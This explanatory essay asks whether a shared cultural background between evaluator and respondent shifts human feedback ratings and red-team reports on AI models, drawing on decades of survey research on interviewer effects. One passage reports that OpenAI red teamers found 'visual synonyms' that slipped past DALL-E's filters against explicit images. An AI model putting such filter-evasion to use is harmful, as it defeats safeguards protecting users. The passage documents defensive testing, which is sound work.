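# Does the cultural match between evaluator and respondent change what human feedback and red-team reports reveal about AI models?

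## Who is the evaluator and who is the respondent when people test an AI model?

AI companies rely on people to judge their chatbots. Raters score or compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model on their choices. Red teamers try to make the model fail and report the failures so the company can fix them. In both jobs, as in an opinion survey, one party asks for a judgement and another gives it. Survey researchers have long known that answers can change with the person who asks. The evaluator is the party that asks the questions, runs the test or commissions the judgement, and the respondent is the party whose answers are recorded. The two have a cultural match when they share a relevant background, such as nationality, ethnicity, language or religion.

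A rater in Nairobi or Manila might compare two chatbot answers for a developer in California, click on the better one and go on to the next pair. Many people are in roughly this position. In Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed online data workers from 30 countries, reports that most live in low-wage countries. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a worker in India who compared two models' answers to one prompt. For *AI Is a Lot of Work*, Dzieza (2023) interviewed a Kenyan worker whose instructions for one task nearly matched OpenAI's. He had probably helped train ChatGPT, for about $3 an hour, without knowing it.

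Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether word choice affects which text evaluators prefer. They recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, and showed them pairs of scientific abstracts of similar content and length. One abstract in each pair contained more of the words, such as "firstly" and "generalizability", that a Meta model uses far more often after training on human feedback than before it. Juzek and Ward excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. The rest chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time, a small preference but unlikely to be chance.

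The source of the preference is less clear. Juzek and Ward suggest that younger people, or speakers of particular varieties of English, may like such words. They also suggest that the task itself may be responsible, since a person who skims unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. Time pressure would make that worse. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a rater on Google's AI products who had ten minutes for each task.

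In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) add more possible influences from behavioural science. A rater may have no opinion and click anyway. The wording of the question or the order of the answers can affect the choice. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. These influences are large enough to matter. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

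A rater's click may also depend on what they think the developer wants to see. The workers Dzieza wrote about had reason to wonder, because a wrong guess could get them banned from a task.

### From a click to a changed model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns these clicks into changes in the model. Coyne (2026) describes four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. First, raters rank several outputs. If more than one person has judged an output, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority. The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that predicts people's choices by giving any possible answer a score. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

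Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example. Someone asked whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources, and the rater preferred that answer. The usual reward model treats such a choice as a noisy sign of a difference in score:

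P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Here x is the prompt and r(x, A) is the score of answer A to that prompt. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The 52.4% in Juzek and Ward's experiment corresponds to a score gap d of about 0.1.

A gap that small can still matter. In the last step the developer maximises the expected score minus a penalty, weighted by a number τ, for drifting away from the earlier version of the model. The exact solution to that problem multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(d/τ). With τ at 0.1, a gap of 0.1 makes answer A about 2.7 times as likely, relative to B, as it was before training. (Direct preference optimisation, a related method, skips the separate reward model but learns from the same comparisons.)

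Two features of the formula matter for cultural match. First, r depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on the rater or whoever asked her. If she picked A partly because she thought a Californian company would like it, that part of her choice still goes into A's score. Second, only differences in score count. If she is too polite to call the product bad and would mark both answers up by the same amount, her politeness cancels out of the comparison, though it would inflate a rating on a scale of one to five. If she marks up only the more cautious answer because she expects the company to favour it, the effect does not cancel.

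### From a test conversation to a report

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs red-team exercises with outside experts. The company picks testers to suit the risks it wants to examine, and lists geographic location and languages among the things that may vary across a team. It decides which version of the model they will see, then gives them an interface and instructions. The testers talk to the model and try to make it misbehave. For each finding, they usually record the conversation, a category, a risk level (such as low, medium or high) and notes on why they chose that level. OpenAI combines the findings and turns some of them into automated tests. In one exercise on its image generator DALL-E, testers found "visual synonyms" that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and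 OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

Procedures differ a great deal between organisations. In some exercises, one person prompts the model, another judges the result and a third reports it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. They argue that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal.

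A red teamer is the evaluator while she tests the model, which is the respondent, but she becomes the respondent when she reports her findings to the developer, who then evaluates them. So if a tester in Manila reports fewer failures than a tester in San Francisco, the model may have behaved better towards her, or she may have seen the same failures and left some out or rated them as milder. The developer can't tell which happened from the number of reported failures alone.

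### Four meanings of "match"

People who worry about culture in AI testing can have any of four pairings in mind.

The pairing of developer and rater is the closest to a survey interview, with the developer as evaluator and the rater as respondent. The rater may answer a foreign company differently from a local one, and so may a red teamer writing a report. But the respondent may not know who the evaluator is. The Kenyan workers in Dzieza's article mostly knew their employer only as Remotasks, a website. Remotasks belonged to Scale AI, a Californian data vendor whose customers included OpenAI, but neither the Remotasks website nor Scale AI's mentioned the other. In such cases, the evaluator can influence answers only through the contractor, the instructions and the worker's guesses.

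The match between the rater and the group that the content is about is separate from the match between evaluator and respondent. The developer is still the evaluator and the rater is still the respondent, but the group takes no part. A rater may belong to that group (the in-group) or not (the out-group). Dzieza describes a case in which the lack of a match seems to have mattered. Google had workers in India label Reddit posts by emotion. Employees of Surge AI, a labelling company, who knew American internet culture, relabelled the data and judged 30% of the labels wrong. For example, "hell yeah my brother" had been labelled as annoyance. The figure is a rough guide at best, because Surge sells this kind of expertise and Google had stripped the posts of context. But the case suggests that the workers misunderstood the posts, a problem that would arise whoever had commissioned the labels.

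When a red teamer tests a model, the human is the evaluator and the model is the respondent. A model has no nationality, so a cultural match can only mean something like a shared language, or a background that the tester mentions and the model adapts to. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) describes a model whose answers changed depending on the country the user claimed to come from.

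The remaining pairing is between the raters and the model's users. The raters are respondents and the developer is the evaluator, but users are neither. Whether the raters resemble the users is a matter of sampling, like whether a pollster's sample resembles the electorate. Even if the sample were representative, raters could still tell the developer what it wants to hear.

How much a mismatch matters also depends on what the developer wants raters for, and Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may serve as an extension of the designers, judging new cases as the designers would. They may provide independent evidence, for example about what a community finds offensive. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the population whose verdict should settle the matter. A rater in Nairobi who tries to guess what designers in California want is doing her job well if she is there as an extension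 of them, but not if her answer is meant to be evidence of what Kenyans think. Developers often don't state which role they intend, although the wording of a question can suggest one. One of Coyne's examples, "Which best fits company policy?", suggests that raters are an extension of the designers.

### Composition effects and reporting effects

Across the four pairings, culture can change the results in two ways. It can produce a composition effect, where results differ because different people answered, and a reporting effect, where results differ because the same kind of person reports differently to a different evaluator.

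Suppose Kenyan and American raters judge whether each answer in a set of chatbot answers is offensive, and a coin toss decides whether each rater works for a Kenyan or an American evaluator. The numbers below are invented, and each is the share of answers that raters mark as offensive.

| | Kenyan evaluator | American evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan raters | 60% | 50% |
| American raters | 30% | 40% |

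Differences down a column show a composition effect, because the evaluator stays the same while the people change, and differences along a row show a reporting effect. In this example, the share of answers marked offensive is ten points lower in both groups when the evaluator is from the other country, so the reporting effect depends on the match. If both rows had instead dropped by ten points from left to right, the effect would depend on the evaluator's nationality and not on the match. If there were no reporting effect, the two numbers in each row would be equal.

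Now let an American company run the study alone, with raters from both countries. Only the right-hand column exists. The company sees 50% against 40% and concludes that Kenyans and Americans differ by ten points in what they find offensive. Between the two matched cells the gap is twenty. One can write each cell as J + R, where J is the group's judgement and R is the shift due to the evaluator. The company has then measured (J for Kenyans − J for Americans) + (R for Kenyans − R for Americans). Hiring more raters makes the sum more precise but never separates the two brackets, because the evaluator stays the same throughout. (Even the full table doesn't settle which of a group's two answers is closer to what its members think.)

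The usual checks on data quality don't help much. Teams mostly check whether raters agree with each other, but Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that raters can agree while sharing the same flawed assumption. If every rater leans towards what the company seems to want, agreement goes up. Ghafouri and colleagues propose better checks: repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order, or testing whether different groups read a term in the same way. Data could pass all four and still contain a reporting effect, since none of them changes who is asking.

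Juzek and Ward's experiment tests one pairing, with raters from the Global South and evaluators from a university in Florida. Adding American raters with the same evaluators might have shown whether the taste for certain words is regional. The experiment would have needed a different evaluator to show whether the raters chose what they thought an American university would like.

### What "culture" stands for in the data

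"Kenyan" and "American" are crude labels. Researchers can't observe a person's culture directly, so they record a proxy. Studies of interviewers and raters typically use nationality or ethnicity, while research on language technology more often uses language. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of work on the cultural abilities of language systems, found that 72.8% of papers used language as the main proxy, 22.2% used a country or region and 5% used something else.

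Each proxy for culture misses some differences between people. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) notes that a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticizes the use of nationality because it hides ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within a country and leaves out diasporas. Juzek and Ward's recruits could come from any of 29 countries, including Bangladesh and Zimbabwe. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) takes the milder view that proxies are partial but still useful, which seems right as long as researchers state which proxy they used.

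In research on matching, a poor proxy can distort the result in either direction. Suppose raters hold back because of a difference in religion, but the study records only nationality. If three-quarters of the same-nationality pairs share a religion, and one-quarter of the other pairs do, a true effect of ten points will look like five. A small or null result for nationality is therefore weak evidence that background makes no difference. But nationality also correlates with differences other than culture, such as pay. The Kenyan workers Dzieza spoke with in 2023 were earning $1 to $3 an hour, while workers in the United States on the same platform generally earned $10 to $25. A gap between those two groups might have more to do with money, and with how much each risked by annoying the client, than with culture.

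## How much do survey answers depend on who asks?

Survey researchers began to study this question seriously in the 1940s. In 1947 NORC, an American survey organisation, started a research programme on interviewers under Herbert Hyman. Hyman's team found that Black respondents in Memphis expressed more patriotic feelings to white interviewers than to Black ones. Adida, Ferree and colleagues (2016), in *Who's Asking?*, count this among the earliest demonstrations that the interviewer's race can change an answer. In the 1970s Hatchett and Schuman found that white Americans expressed more support for interracial marriage and integrated schools when the interviewer was Black.

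Some of the questions that moved did not mention race. Kim, Krosnick and Lelkes, who review this literature in *Race of Interviewer Effects in Telephone Surveys*, describe a 1971 study in which Schuman and Converse asked Black respondents to name their favourite actors. The respondents named more Black actors and fewer white ones to Black interviewers. But racial topics were the main problem. Schaeffer (1980), in *Evaluating Race-of-Interviewer Effects In a National Survey*, found effects on those topics large enough to justify giving respondents an interviewer of their own race, and only a few such effects elsewhere. Davis, whose work Adida and colleagues cite, looked at a 1984 election survey of Black Americans. Answers to more than 60% of the attitude questions correlated with the interviewer's race. (That figure shows how widespread the effect was, though not how large.)

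*Explaining Interviewer Effects* (West and Blom, 2017) reviews decades of research on how interviewers affect each stage of a survey. *Citizenship and Surveys* (Gengler, Le and Wittrock, 2019), a paper on Qatar, counted 30 studies of the interviewer's race or ethnicity in that review, more than for gender, age or experience. In 25 of the 30, respondents gave more socially desirable answers, usually less offensive ones, to interviewers from another group. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well established, but the count doesn't measure its size, and journals may not have published studies that found no effect. Nearly all of the evidence also came from rich Western countries, especially the United States, so the pattern could have been specific to American race relations.

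None of the 30 studies examined who had agreed to be interviewed, though differences in who agrees can look like a reporting effect. Kim and colleagues pooled 36 telephone polls from the 2008 American presidential election, covering more than 220,000 registered voters, and found that Black interviewers recorded more support for Barack Obama than white interviewers did. They traced the gap to recruitment rather than politeness. A larger share of the Black interviewers' respondents were Black, and Black voters favoured Obama whoever called them.

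### Fourteen African countries

Adida and colleagues studied this question using Afrobarometer, a series of face-to-face opinion surveys across Africa. Afrobarometer recorded each interviewer's home language but not their ethnicity, and language is a poor substitute. In one round, 36% of respondents spoke a different language at home from the one associated with their ethnic group. So the researchers asked the survey's director in each country to code the interviewers' race and ethnicity. In Zambia, where the director did not reply, country experts coded them from the interviewers' names. The resulting data covered 1,121 interviewers and about 33,000 interviews in 14 countries. The researchers treated an interview as matched if the interviewer and respondent belonged to the same ethnic group.

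Respondents can only react to a match if they notice it. Afrobarometer interviewers give their names at the start, and respondents can see their faces and hear their accents. When Adida and colleagues kept only the interviewers whose ethnicity the directors thought easy to recognise, the results hardly changed. Respondents are more likely to miss a match in telephone surveys. Pew Research Center (2017) asked American respondents to guess their interviewer's race or ethnicity by telephone, and many guessed wrong.

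Afrobarometer also did not assign interviewers at random, which was a more serious difficulty. It sends teams to places where they speak the language, and its directors try not to pair people from groups with a history of conflict. In South Africa, 82% of Xhosa respondents had a Xhosa interviewer, compared with less than 5% expected by chance. Simply comparing matched and mismatched interviews would therefore mix the effect of matching with differences between regions and groups. Adida and colleagues adjusted for region, each person's ethnic group, and whether the interview took place in the respondent's home language. They also compared matched and mismatched interviews by the same interviewer, and most of the results held. Recruitment doesn't seem to explain the results either, since people were about equally willing to be interviewed in both cases, and about 2.7% of answers were missing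 in both.

In the raw figures, 23% of Ugandan respondents interviewed by someone from their own group said they felt more attached to their ethnicity than to their country, compared with 17% of those interviewed by an outsider. Among Kenyan respondents, 26% of those interviewed by someone from their own group said they trusted Kenyans of other ethnicities, compared with 35% of those interviewed by an outsider.

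In the adjusted results for all 14 countries, respondents described their own ethnic group as richer, more influential and better treated when the interviewer came from a different group. The largest effect was on answers about whether the government treated their group unfairly. Respondents also expressed more support for democracy, the president and the ruling party to these interviewers, and more said they had voted. Fewer could name their member of parliament, perhaps because they made less effort to remember. Answers about hardship differed less. Respondents were less likely to say they feared crime at home, but the differences for going without food, cash or clean water were too small to distinguish from chance. Interviewers more often described respondents from other groups as hostile or suspicious.

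Most of these effects were small. Adida and colleagues measured them in standard deviations, which allow comparison between questions with different scales. The largest effects in South Africa were about one standard deviation and up to ten times those in the pooled data, so the pooled effects must be about a tenth of a standard deviation. That is five percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly.

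Some ethnic differences between interviewer and respondent matter much more than others, which an average over all mismatched interviews hides. A Kikuyu respondent in Kenya may care little that an interviewer is Embu, because the two groups are political allies. A Luo interviewer may matter more, because the Kikuyu and Luo have a history of conflict. Adida and colleagues used an existing list of politically relevant groups to separate such cases. In nearly every comparison, the effect of a mismatch was larger when both people came from groups on the list. Those interviews accounted for all of the shift in support for democracy, the president and the ruling party.

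Among white South Africans, 17% said life was better than under apartheid when the interviewer was white, and 45% said so when the interviewer was Black. They also rated their own group's economic position one standard deviation higher when the interviewer was Black. Adida and colleagues regard these differences as close to the upper limit for Africa.

They also expected answers to depend on the ethnicity of the head of state, because in many African countries a question about the president is partly a question about his ethnic group. An interviewer from that group might take criticism personally, and a respondent from it might want to defend her group in front of an outsider. The data give some support to both ideas. When the interviewer was an outsider who shared the president's ethnicity, respondents reported less trust in opposition parties and rated the government's handling of the economy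 more highly. Respondents who shared the president's ethnicity reported more trust in the ruling party when the interviewer was an outsider. But answers to most political questions showed no such systematic difference, so the evidence is weaker than for rivalry between groups.

In South Africa, where the president was Black, both white and Black respondents rated him much higher when the interviewer was Black than when the interviewer was white. On this question, the interviewer's race affected the answers, regardless of whether it matched the respondent's. A study that recorded only "matched" or "mismatched" would have averaged a rise among Black respondents with a fall among white respondents, and might have found no effect.

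The risk of bias is greatest when researchers compare ethnic groups, because some groups get a matched interviewer far more often than others. Adida and colleagues reran two published analyses, accounting for whether the interviewer and respondent shared an ethnicity. The finding on how policy preferences vary between ethnic groups became stronger. The finding on whether exposure to the slave trade reduced trust did not change, because exposure was unrelated to who did the interviewing. An AI company that compares raters from several countries faces a risk similar to that in the first analysis if the raters work through different local contractors.

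### Refugees who rate their aid

*The role of interviewer ethnicity on survey responses* (Miles, Els and Ramizova, 2022) reports a much larger effect. Miles and colleagues surveyed Rohingya refugees in a camp in Bangladesh about the aid they received. Local Bangladeshis do most of the interviewing there, and Rohingya refugees often have strained relations with the local population. For this survey, a Rohingya team completed 717 interviews and a Bangladeshi team completed 639. The researchers drew random map points for each team in the same five camp sections, so the two groups of respondents should have been much alike.

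Answers to 34 of the 40 questions differed significantly between respondents who spoke to a Rohingya interviewer and those who spoke to a Bangladeshi one. Between 63% and 87% of respondents with a Rohingya interviewer rated education, food, health and shelter services bad or very bad, depending on the service, while most of those with a Bangladeshi interviewer rated the same services good or very good. If one respondent were picked at random from each group, there would be only a 15% chance that the one with the Rohingya interviewer had rated food higher, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

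The results on abuse are more troubling. When the interviewer was Rohingya, 17% of respondents (119 people) said they had seen a Bangladeshi aid worker threaten someone in their community, but none said so to a Bangladeshi interviewer. For rudeness, the figures were 32% and 2%. Respondents were also about 38 percentage points more likely to tell a Rohingya interviewer that they had sold food aid. Answers about borrowing food or money from neighbours did not differ significantly.

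Differences this large are hard to attribute to chance, or to recruitment, since few people in the camps refuse an interview. But the two teams differed in more than ethnicity. The Bangladeshi interviewers had more experience with questionnaires, and the Rohingya interviewers had extra training in open-ended interviewing. Miles and colleagues could not say whether these differences affected the answers. The survey also had no Bangladeshi respondents, so it can't separate the effect of sharing an ethnicity with the interviewer from an effect that Bangladeshi interviewers might have on respondents of any ethnicity.

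The camp survey resembles AI testing more closely than the African surveys do in one respect. The refugees were judging a service and could easily see a Bangladeshi interviewer as representing the people who provided it. A rater who judges a chatbot for the company that makes it is in a similar position, though she usually has much less to lose.

### Why people might change their answers

The usual explanation is social desirability. Most people want others to think well of them, and it is rude to insult a stranger's group to her face. If this explains the differences, answers should shift towards whatever the respondent thinks the interviewer approves of, and should not change when the interviewer's background gives no clue to her opinion. *The Effects of the Race of the Interviewer on Race-Related Attitudes*, which draws on American election surveys, reports a result that fits this well.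 Black respondents expressed much more warmth towards white people when the interviewer was white, but their warmth towards Black people did not depend on the interviewer's race. The camp survey fits less well. Respondents also reported more rudeness by Rohingya aid workers when the interviewer was Rohingya, and politeness would give them no reason to hide that from a Bangladeshi interviewer.

A respondent may also defer to someone with more education, money or power. If so, people of lower status should adjust their answers for interviewers of higher status, but not the reverse. Some of the evidence fits this pattern, including the camp survey, where the refugees depended on a system that Bangladeshis largely ran. It is harder to explain why white Americans and white South Africans changed their answers for Black interviewers. Black interviewers in South Africa did share the race of those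 in government, but if that counts as higher status, deference could explain almost any result. Black South Africans did not behave very deferentially either. White interviewers found them more hostile and less cooperative than Black interviewers did, and Black respondents were more willing to tell a white interviewer than a Black one that they had gone without food. Adida and colleagues speculate that these respondents wanted to remind white people that inequality had outlasted apartheid.

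A respondent may also fear that her answer will reach someone who can punish her or stop her rations. If so, her answers should shift wherever honesty could get her into trouble, whichever group the question is about. The shift should be larger when the interviewer seems close to people in power, and smaller when she believes her answers are anonymous. Fear would explain why refugees kept quiet in front of Bangladeshi interviewers about food sales and about aid workers of both ethnicities, although they admitted to selling shelter materials about equally often to both teams. Adida and colleagues also cite work by Asunka, who found that Afrobarometer answers vary with who the respondent believes sent the interviewer. On many questions, though, fear and politeness would lead to the same answer. Either could make a refugee tell a Bangladeshi interviewer that the food is good.

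Shared knowledge could matter even if the respondent has nothing to hide, because some remarks are only worth making to someone who will understand them. A respondent might not bother to tell a foreigner that a leaflet used the wrong form of address for an older woman if she would first have to explain the forms of address. If so, respondents should make more remarks, and more specific ones, when an interviewer with the same background asks open questions, but their answers should change little when they only have to choose between "good" and "bad". Survey researchers have barely tested this, since most of the questions above offered fixed answers. The question about favourite actors is an exception. Black respondents may have named more Black actors to Black interviewers because they expected the interviewers to know them, but politeness would produce the same result. This is only a guess,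 but shared knowledge could well matter more for red-team reports than for most surveys, because the reports contain free-text notes.

In all four of these accounts, the respondent has a settled view and decides how much of it to report. Kim and colleagues suggest that the interviewer may instead change the view itself. People often have no ready answer to a survey question and put one together from whatever comes to mind. Half an hour with a friendly, competent Black interviewer may bring favourable thoughts about Black people to mind, and the resulting answer is sincere. The effect should then be strongest among people who have not made up their minds. Adida and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that a respondent who praises the president to an outsider really feels warmer towards him at that moment. If so, the evaluator changes J as well as R, and judgement and reporting don't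 separate as cleanly as the formula J + R suggests.

### What one interviewer can do to a sample

Interviewers who share a background still conduct interviews differently. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020) list differences such as misreading a question, hinting at the answer when a respondent hesitates, and letting an opinion show. As a result, the answers each interviewer collects resemble each other more than they should.

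The intra-interviewer correlation, ρ, measures how much answers collected by the same interviewer resemble each other. It is the share of the variation in answers that lies between interviewers, so a ρ of 0.02 means that 2% of the variation lies between them. If ρ is 0, knowing who conducted an interview doesn't help predict the answer.

It isn't, because each interviewer conducts many interviews. Suppose a survey has n interviews, with m for each interviewer, and answers have variance σ². If the interviews were independent, the variance of the average answer would be σ²/n. But each answer also correlates with the m − 1 other answers that the same interviewer collected, so the variance is

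(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Statisticians call the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ the design effect. If 20 interviewers conduct 50 interviews each and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. The 1,000 interviews then provide about as much information as 1,000 / 1.98 ≈ 505 independent ones. For an evenly split yes-or-no question, the 95% margin of error grows from 3.1 percentage points to 4.4.

According to Olson and colleagues, ρ ranges from about 0.001 to 0.20 or more, and the median within a survey is typically below 0.02. The table shows how many independent interviews would give the same precision as 1,000 real ones at different values of ρ.

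| ρ | 20 interviewers, 50 interviews each | 100 interviewers, 10 interviews each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 953 | 991 |
| 0.02 | 505 | 847 |
| 0.20 | 93 | 357 |

Adding interviewers helps much more than adding interviews by the same people. If the 20 interviewers conducted 10,000 interviews at ρ = 0.02, the result would be worth 911 independent ones, and further interviews could never raise that above 1,000. A comparison of cultures therefore needs several interviewers from each, or one person's manner can be mistaken for a cultural difference. This is also a reason for caution about the smaller gaps in the camp survey, because Miles and colleagues used tests that treat every interview as independent. The contrast between 119 reports of threats and none is too large for that to matter much.

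Interviewers influence answers to some questions more than others. Stefkovics, Batiz and colleagues compared 29,330 intra-interviewer correlations from the European Social Survey, covering 984 questions, 28 countries and ten waves. RECENS's *New publication by Ádám Stefkovics, Anna Sára Ligeti et al* (2025) reports that questions about attitudes and other non-factual matters were especially susceptible to this influence, as were questions late in the interview and those for which the interviewer hands over a card listing the possible answers. Earlier research in single countries had suggested the same about attitude questions. Judging one chatbot answer more helpful than another is much more like expressing an attitude than stating a fact such as one's age, which suggests that rating tasks are among the more susceptible.

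However, these correlations can exaggerate the interviewer's influence. *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes* reports that interviewers in the European Social Survey seldom work in more than one region; in three-quarters of the countries it examined, the average was 1.256 regions or fewer per interviewer. If people in a region think alike, their answers will be similar whoever interviews them. To separate the interviewer's effect from the region's, a survey would have to send each interviewer to every region, which is rarely feasible across a whole country.

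The same problem affects a result from Hungary. *He said she said* analyzed 1,548 pairs of interviewer and respondent from a round of the European Social Survey in which the interviewers had also filled in the questionnaire. The interviewer's gender had no direct effect on answers about gender roles, but the interviewer's own attitudes often predicted the respondent's. Respondents may have picked up on what the interviewer thought, or people with similar views may tend to live in the same places. If respondents did pick up on the interviewer's views, matching on a visible trait such as gender would have missed the attitudes that influenced their answers.

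## Are answers given to a matched interviewer more accurate?

In the refugee camp survey, respondents reported threats by Bangladeshi aid workers only to Rohingya interviewers. Those reports were probably true, since it is hard to see why so many people would invent a threat. The food ratings also differed by interviewer, but the survey doesn't show which were accurate. A refugee may have praised bad food to a Bangladeshi interviewer, or criticized passable food to a Rohingya interviewer who had to eat it too.

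An answer is candid if the respondent says what she believes, and accurate if it is true. A woman who says she voted because she wrongly remembers doing so is candid but inaccurate. When the question asks for an opinion, candour and accuracy are nearly the same, because the accurate answer is whatever the respondent thinks, and there is no record to check it against.

A large difference between the answers given to matched and unmatched interviewers shows that the choice of interviewer matters, but not which answers are more accurate. Survey researchers have often recommended matching on the basis of such a difference alone, as Schaeffer did for racial topics. *Risk Factors for Acute Rheumatic Fever*, a New Zealand study, assigned Māori interviewers to Māori participants and Pacific interviewers to Pacific participants because matching "is thought" to make the interview culturally safe and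 the information better. Making people feel safe may be reason enough to match them, but it doesn't show that matching improves the information.

The review *Interviewer effects in public health surveys* found surprisingly little evidence either way on whether matching improves response rates or data validity. According to the review, matched designs may also add bias. For example, if Black interviewers question only Black respondents and white interviewers only white ones, any effect of the interviewer's race becomes part of the measured difference between the groups.

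### What a shared background can do to an interview

The case for matching is that people have less to fear from someone like themselves, speak more freely and are better understood. Cobb, Boland-Perez and LeBaron (2008), in *Race-Matching*, asked thirteen interviewers about a telephone survey, run from Little Rock, Arkansas, on relations between Black and white residents. Interviewers who reached someone of another race handed the call to a colleague. Most came to accept the arrangement because they thought it made respondents more honest. One described Black women who sounded distant until they realized from some turn of phrase that she was Black too, and then talked to her like a friend.

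The same interviewers also described drawbacks. One young Black woman disliked how older respondents pressed her to agree with them by saying things like "You're one of us." A respondent who sees the interviewer as part of the group may say what a good member ought to say. The older respondents also said "You know what I'm saying?", which invites the interviewer to fill in the rest. An interviewer who thinks she knows may record her guess instead of asking, while an outsider can more easily ask obvious questions.

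Respondents may also worry about gossip, especially if the interviewer lives nearby. The sociologist Georg Simmel thought that people confide in strangers. *Testing social theory with a survey experiment* (Sana, Weinreb and Stecklov, 2012) notes that this idea long influenced survey practice without any experimental test. Not everyone wants a match, either. *Ethnic Identity, Questionnaire Content, and the Dilemma of Race Matching*, using two telephone health surveys of Black Americans, found that the preference for a Black interviewer depended on how respondents saw their own ethnic identity.

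Even when respondents are candid with an interviewer, their candid answers may not be recorded. One of the Little Rock interviewers said that white women would whisper to her that they would move house but wouldn't tell anybody why. When she told them this wasn't one of the permitted answers and asked again, they said they wouldn't move, so she recorded the opposite of what they had first told her.

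Contradictions within a set of answers can suggest that some of them are inaccurate. Davis (1997), in *The Direction of Race of Interviewer Effects Among African-Americans*, used a 1984 survey of Black voters and found that they were more likely to say they approved of rivals, such as both political parties or both Ronald Reagan and Jesse Jackson, when the interviewer was white. That looks like deference, and it is some evidence that the answers given to white interviewers were less accurate. It isn't proof, since a person can think well of two rivals. Consistent answers can also be false.

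### Who really voted?

Voting is one of the few subjects on which researchers can check survey answers against records. American officials record who voted, though not for whom. In the 1980s Anderson, Silver and Abramson studied Black respondents in national election surveys from five years between 1964 and 1984, for which survey staff had also looked people up in the official records. They write in *The Effects of the Race of the Interviewer on Race-Related Attitudes* that the interviewer's race substantially affected measures of electoral participation in that study. They could not check answers about racial attitudes, such as warmth towards white Americans, in the same way, because there are no official records of attitudes.

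Matching respondents with interviewers of the same race may make answers about voting less accurate. Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to say they voted when they had not, by as much as nine percentage points in one estimate. *Vote Overreporting While Black* (Jenkins, White and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this was due to linked fate, the sense that what happens to the group will also happen to oneself, or to pressure to live up to what other Black people expect in politics. The evidence favoured pressure, which the presence of a Black interviewer appeared to trigger. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that matching by race may greatly inflate reported Black turnout in surveys.

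Without the official records, a researcher might easily have drawn the opposite conclusion, that Black respondents reported more political activity to Black interviewers because they felt free to talk about it. In the African surveys, respondents were instead more likely to tell an outsider that they had voted. Adida and colleagues had no voting records, so it is not known whether those additional reports were true.

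Even with an outside record, the comparison between groups depends on how false claims are counted. *Measurement and Mismeasurement of the Validity of the Self-reported Vote* argues that researchers should count false claims of voting as a share of actual nonvoters, since almost nobody who voted denies it. Suppose that one group of 100 people contains 40 nonvoters and another contains 20, and that a quarter of the nonvoters in each group lie. The first group then produces ten false claims and the second five, so the first looks twice as dishonest per respondent, although its nonvoters are no more likely to lie. In the 1980 survey, the share of nonvoters who falsely claimed to have voted was only slightly higher among Black respondents than among white ones.

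Records also contain mistakes, and a misspelled name can make an honest voter appear to have lied. But these mistakes could explain the effect of Black interviewers only if they were more common in the records of the people those interviewers questioned.

### Insiders and strangers

Other studies compare interviewers who know the respondents, or at least the town, with outsiders. This differs from matching by ethnicity, because an outsider may share the respondent's ethnicity. But the arguments about trust and gossip are similar, and in some of these studies researchers tried to find out which answers were more accurate.

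Weinreb (2006), in *The Limitations of Stranger-Interviewers in Rural Kenya*, found that insider interviewers got higher response rates and more consistent answers between survey rounds, and that female insiders did best. Consistency is some evidence of accuracy because people may forget answers they made up, but a respondent can also give an insider the same false answer twice.

Repeat interviews have limits even as a check on interviewers. Dillon, Karlan and Udry (2026) used repeat interviews from nine large household surveys and found that interviewers' errors did not average out like random noise. The second interview did not show which way of interviewing was more accurate, so they had to rely on prior beliefs about that to put limits on the size of the error.

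Stecklov, Weinreb and Sana ran an experiment in a town in the Dominican Republic (*Family Planning for Strangers*, 2015). They asked local interviewers which women they knew, then randomly assigned households to an acquaintance, a local stranger or a professional from the capital. All the interviewers were women. Among respondents who knew the interviewer, 43% said they used modern contraception, compared with 53% of those interviewed by a local stranger and 64% of those interviewed by an outsider. Only the difference between locals and outsiders was statistically significant, which suggests that whether the interviewer was local mattered more than whether she knew the respondent.

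Stecklov and colleagues could not check directly whether women had exaggerated to outsiders or held back from local interviewers, so they had interviewers read out the names of nine supposedly famous people, two of whom were invented. About 22% of women claimed to know at least one invented person when the interviewer was local, compared with 41% when she was an outsider. This is good evidence because the researchers knew that every such claim was false. There was also reason to doubt the national sterilisation figures, because Dominican surveys recorded a higher rate in towns and cities than surveys in any of the 14 other countries compared, even though some of those countries had lower birth rates.

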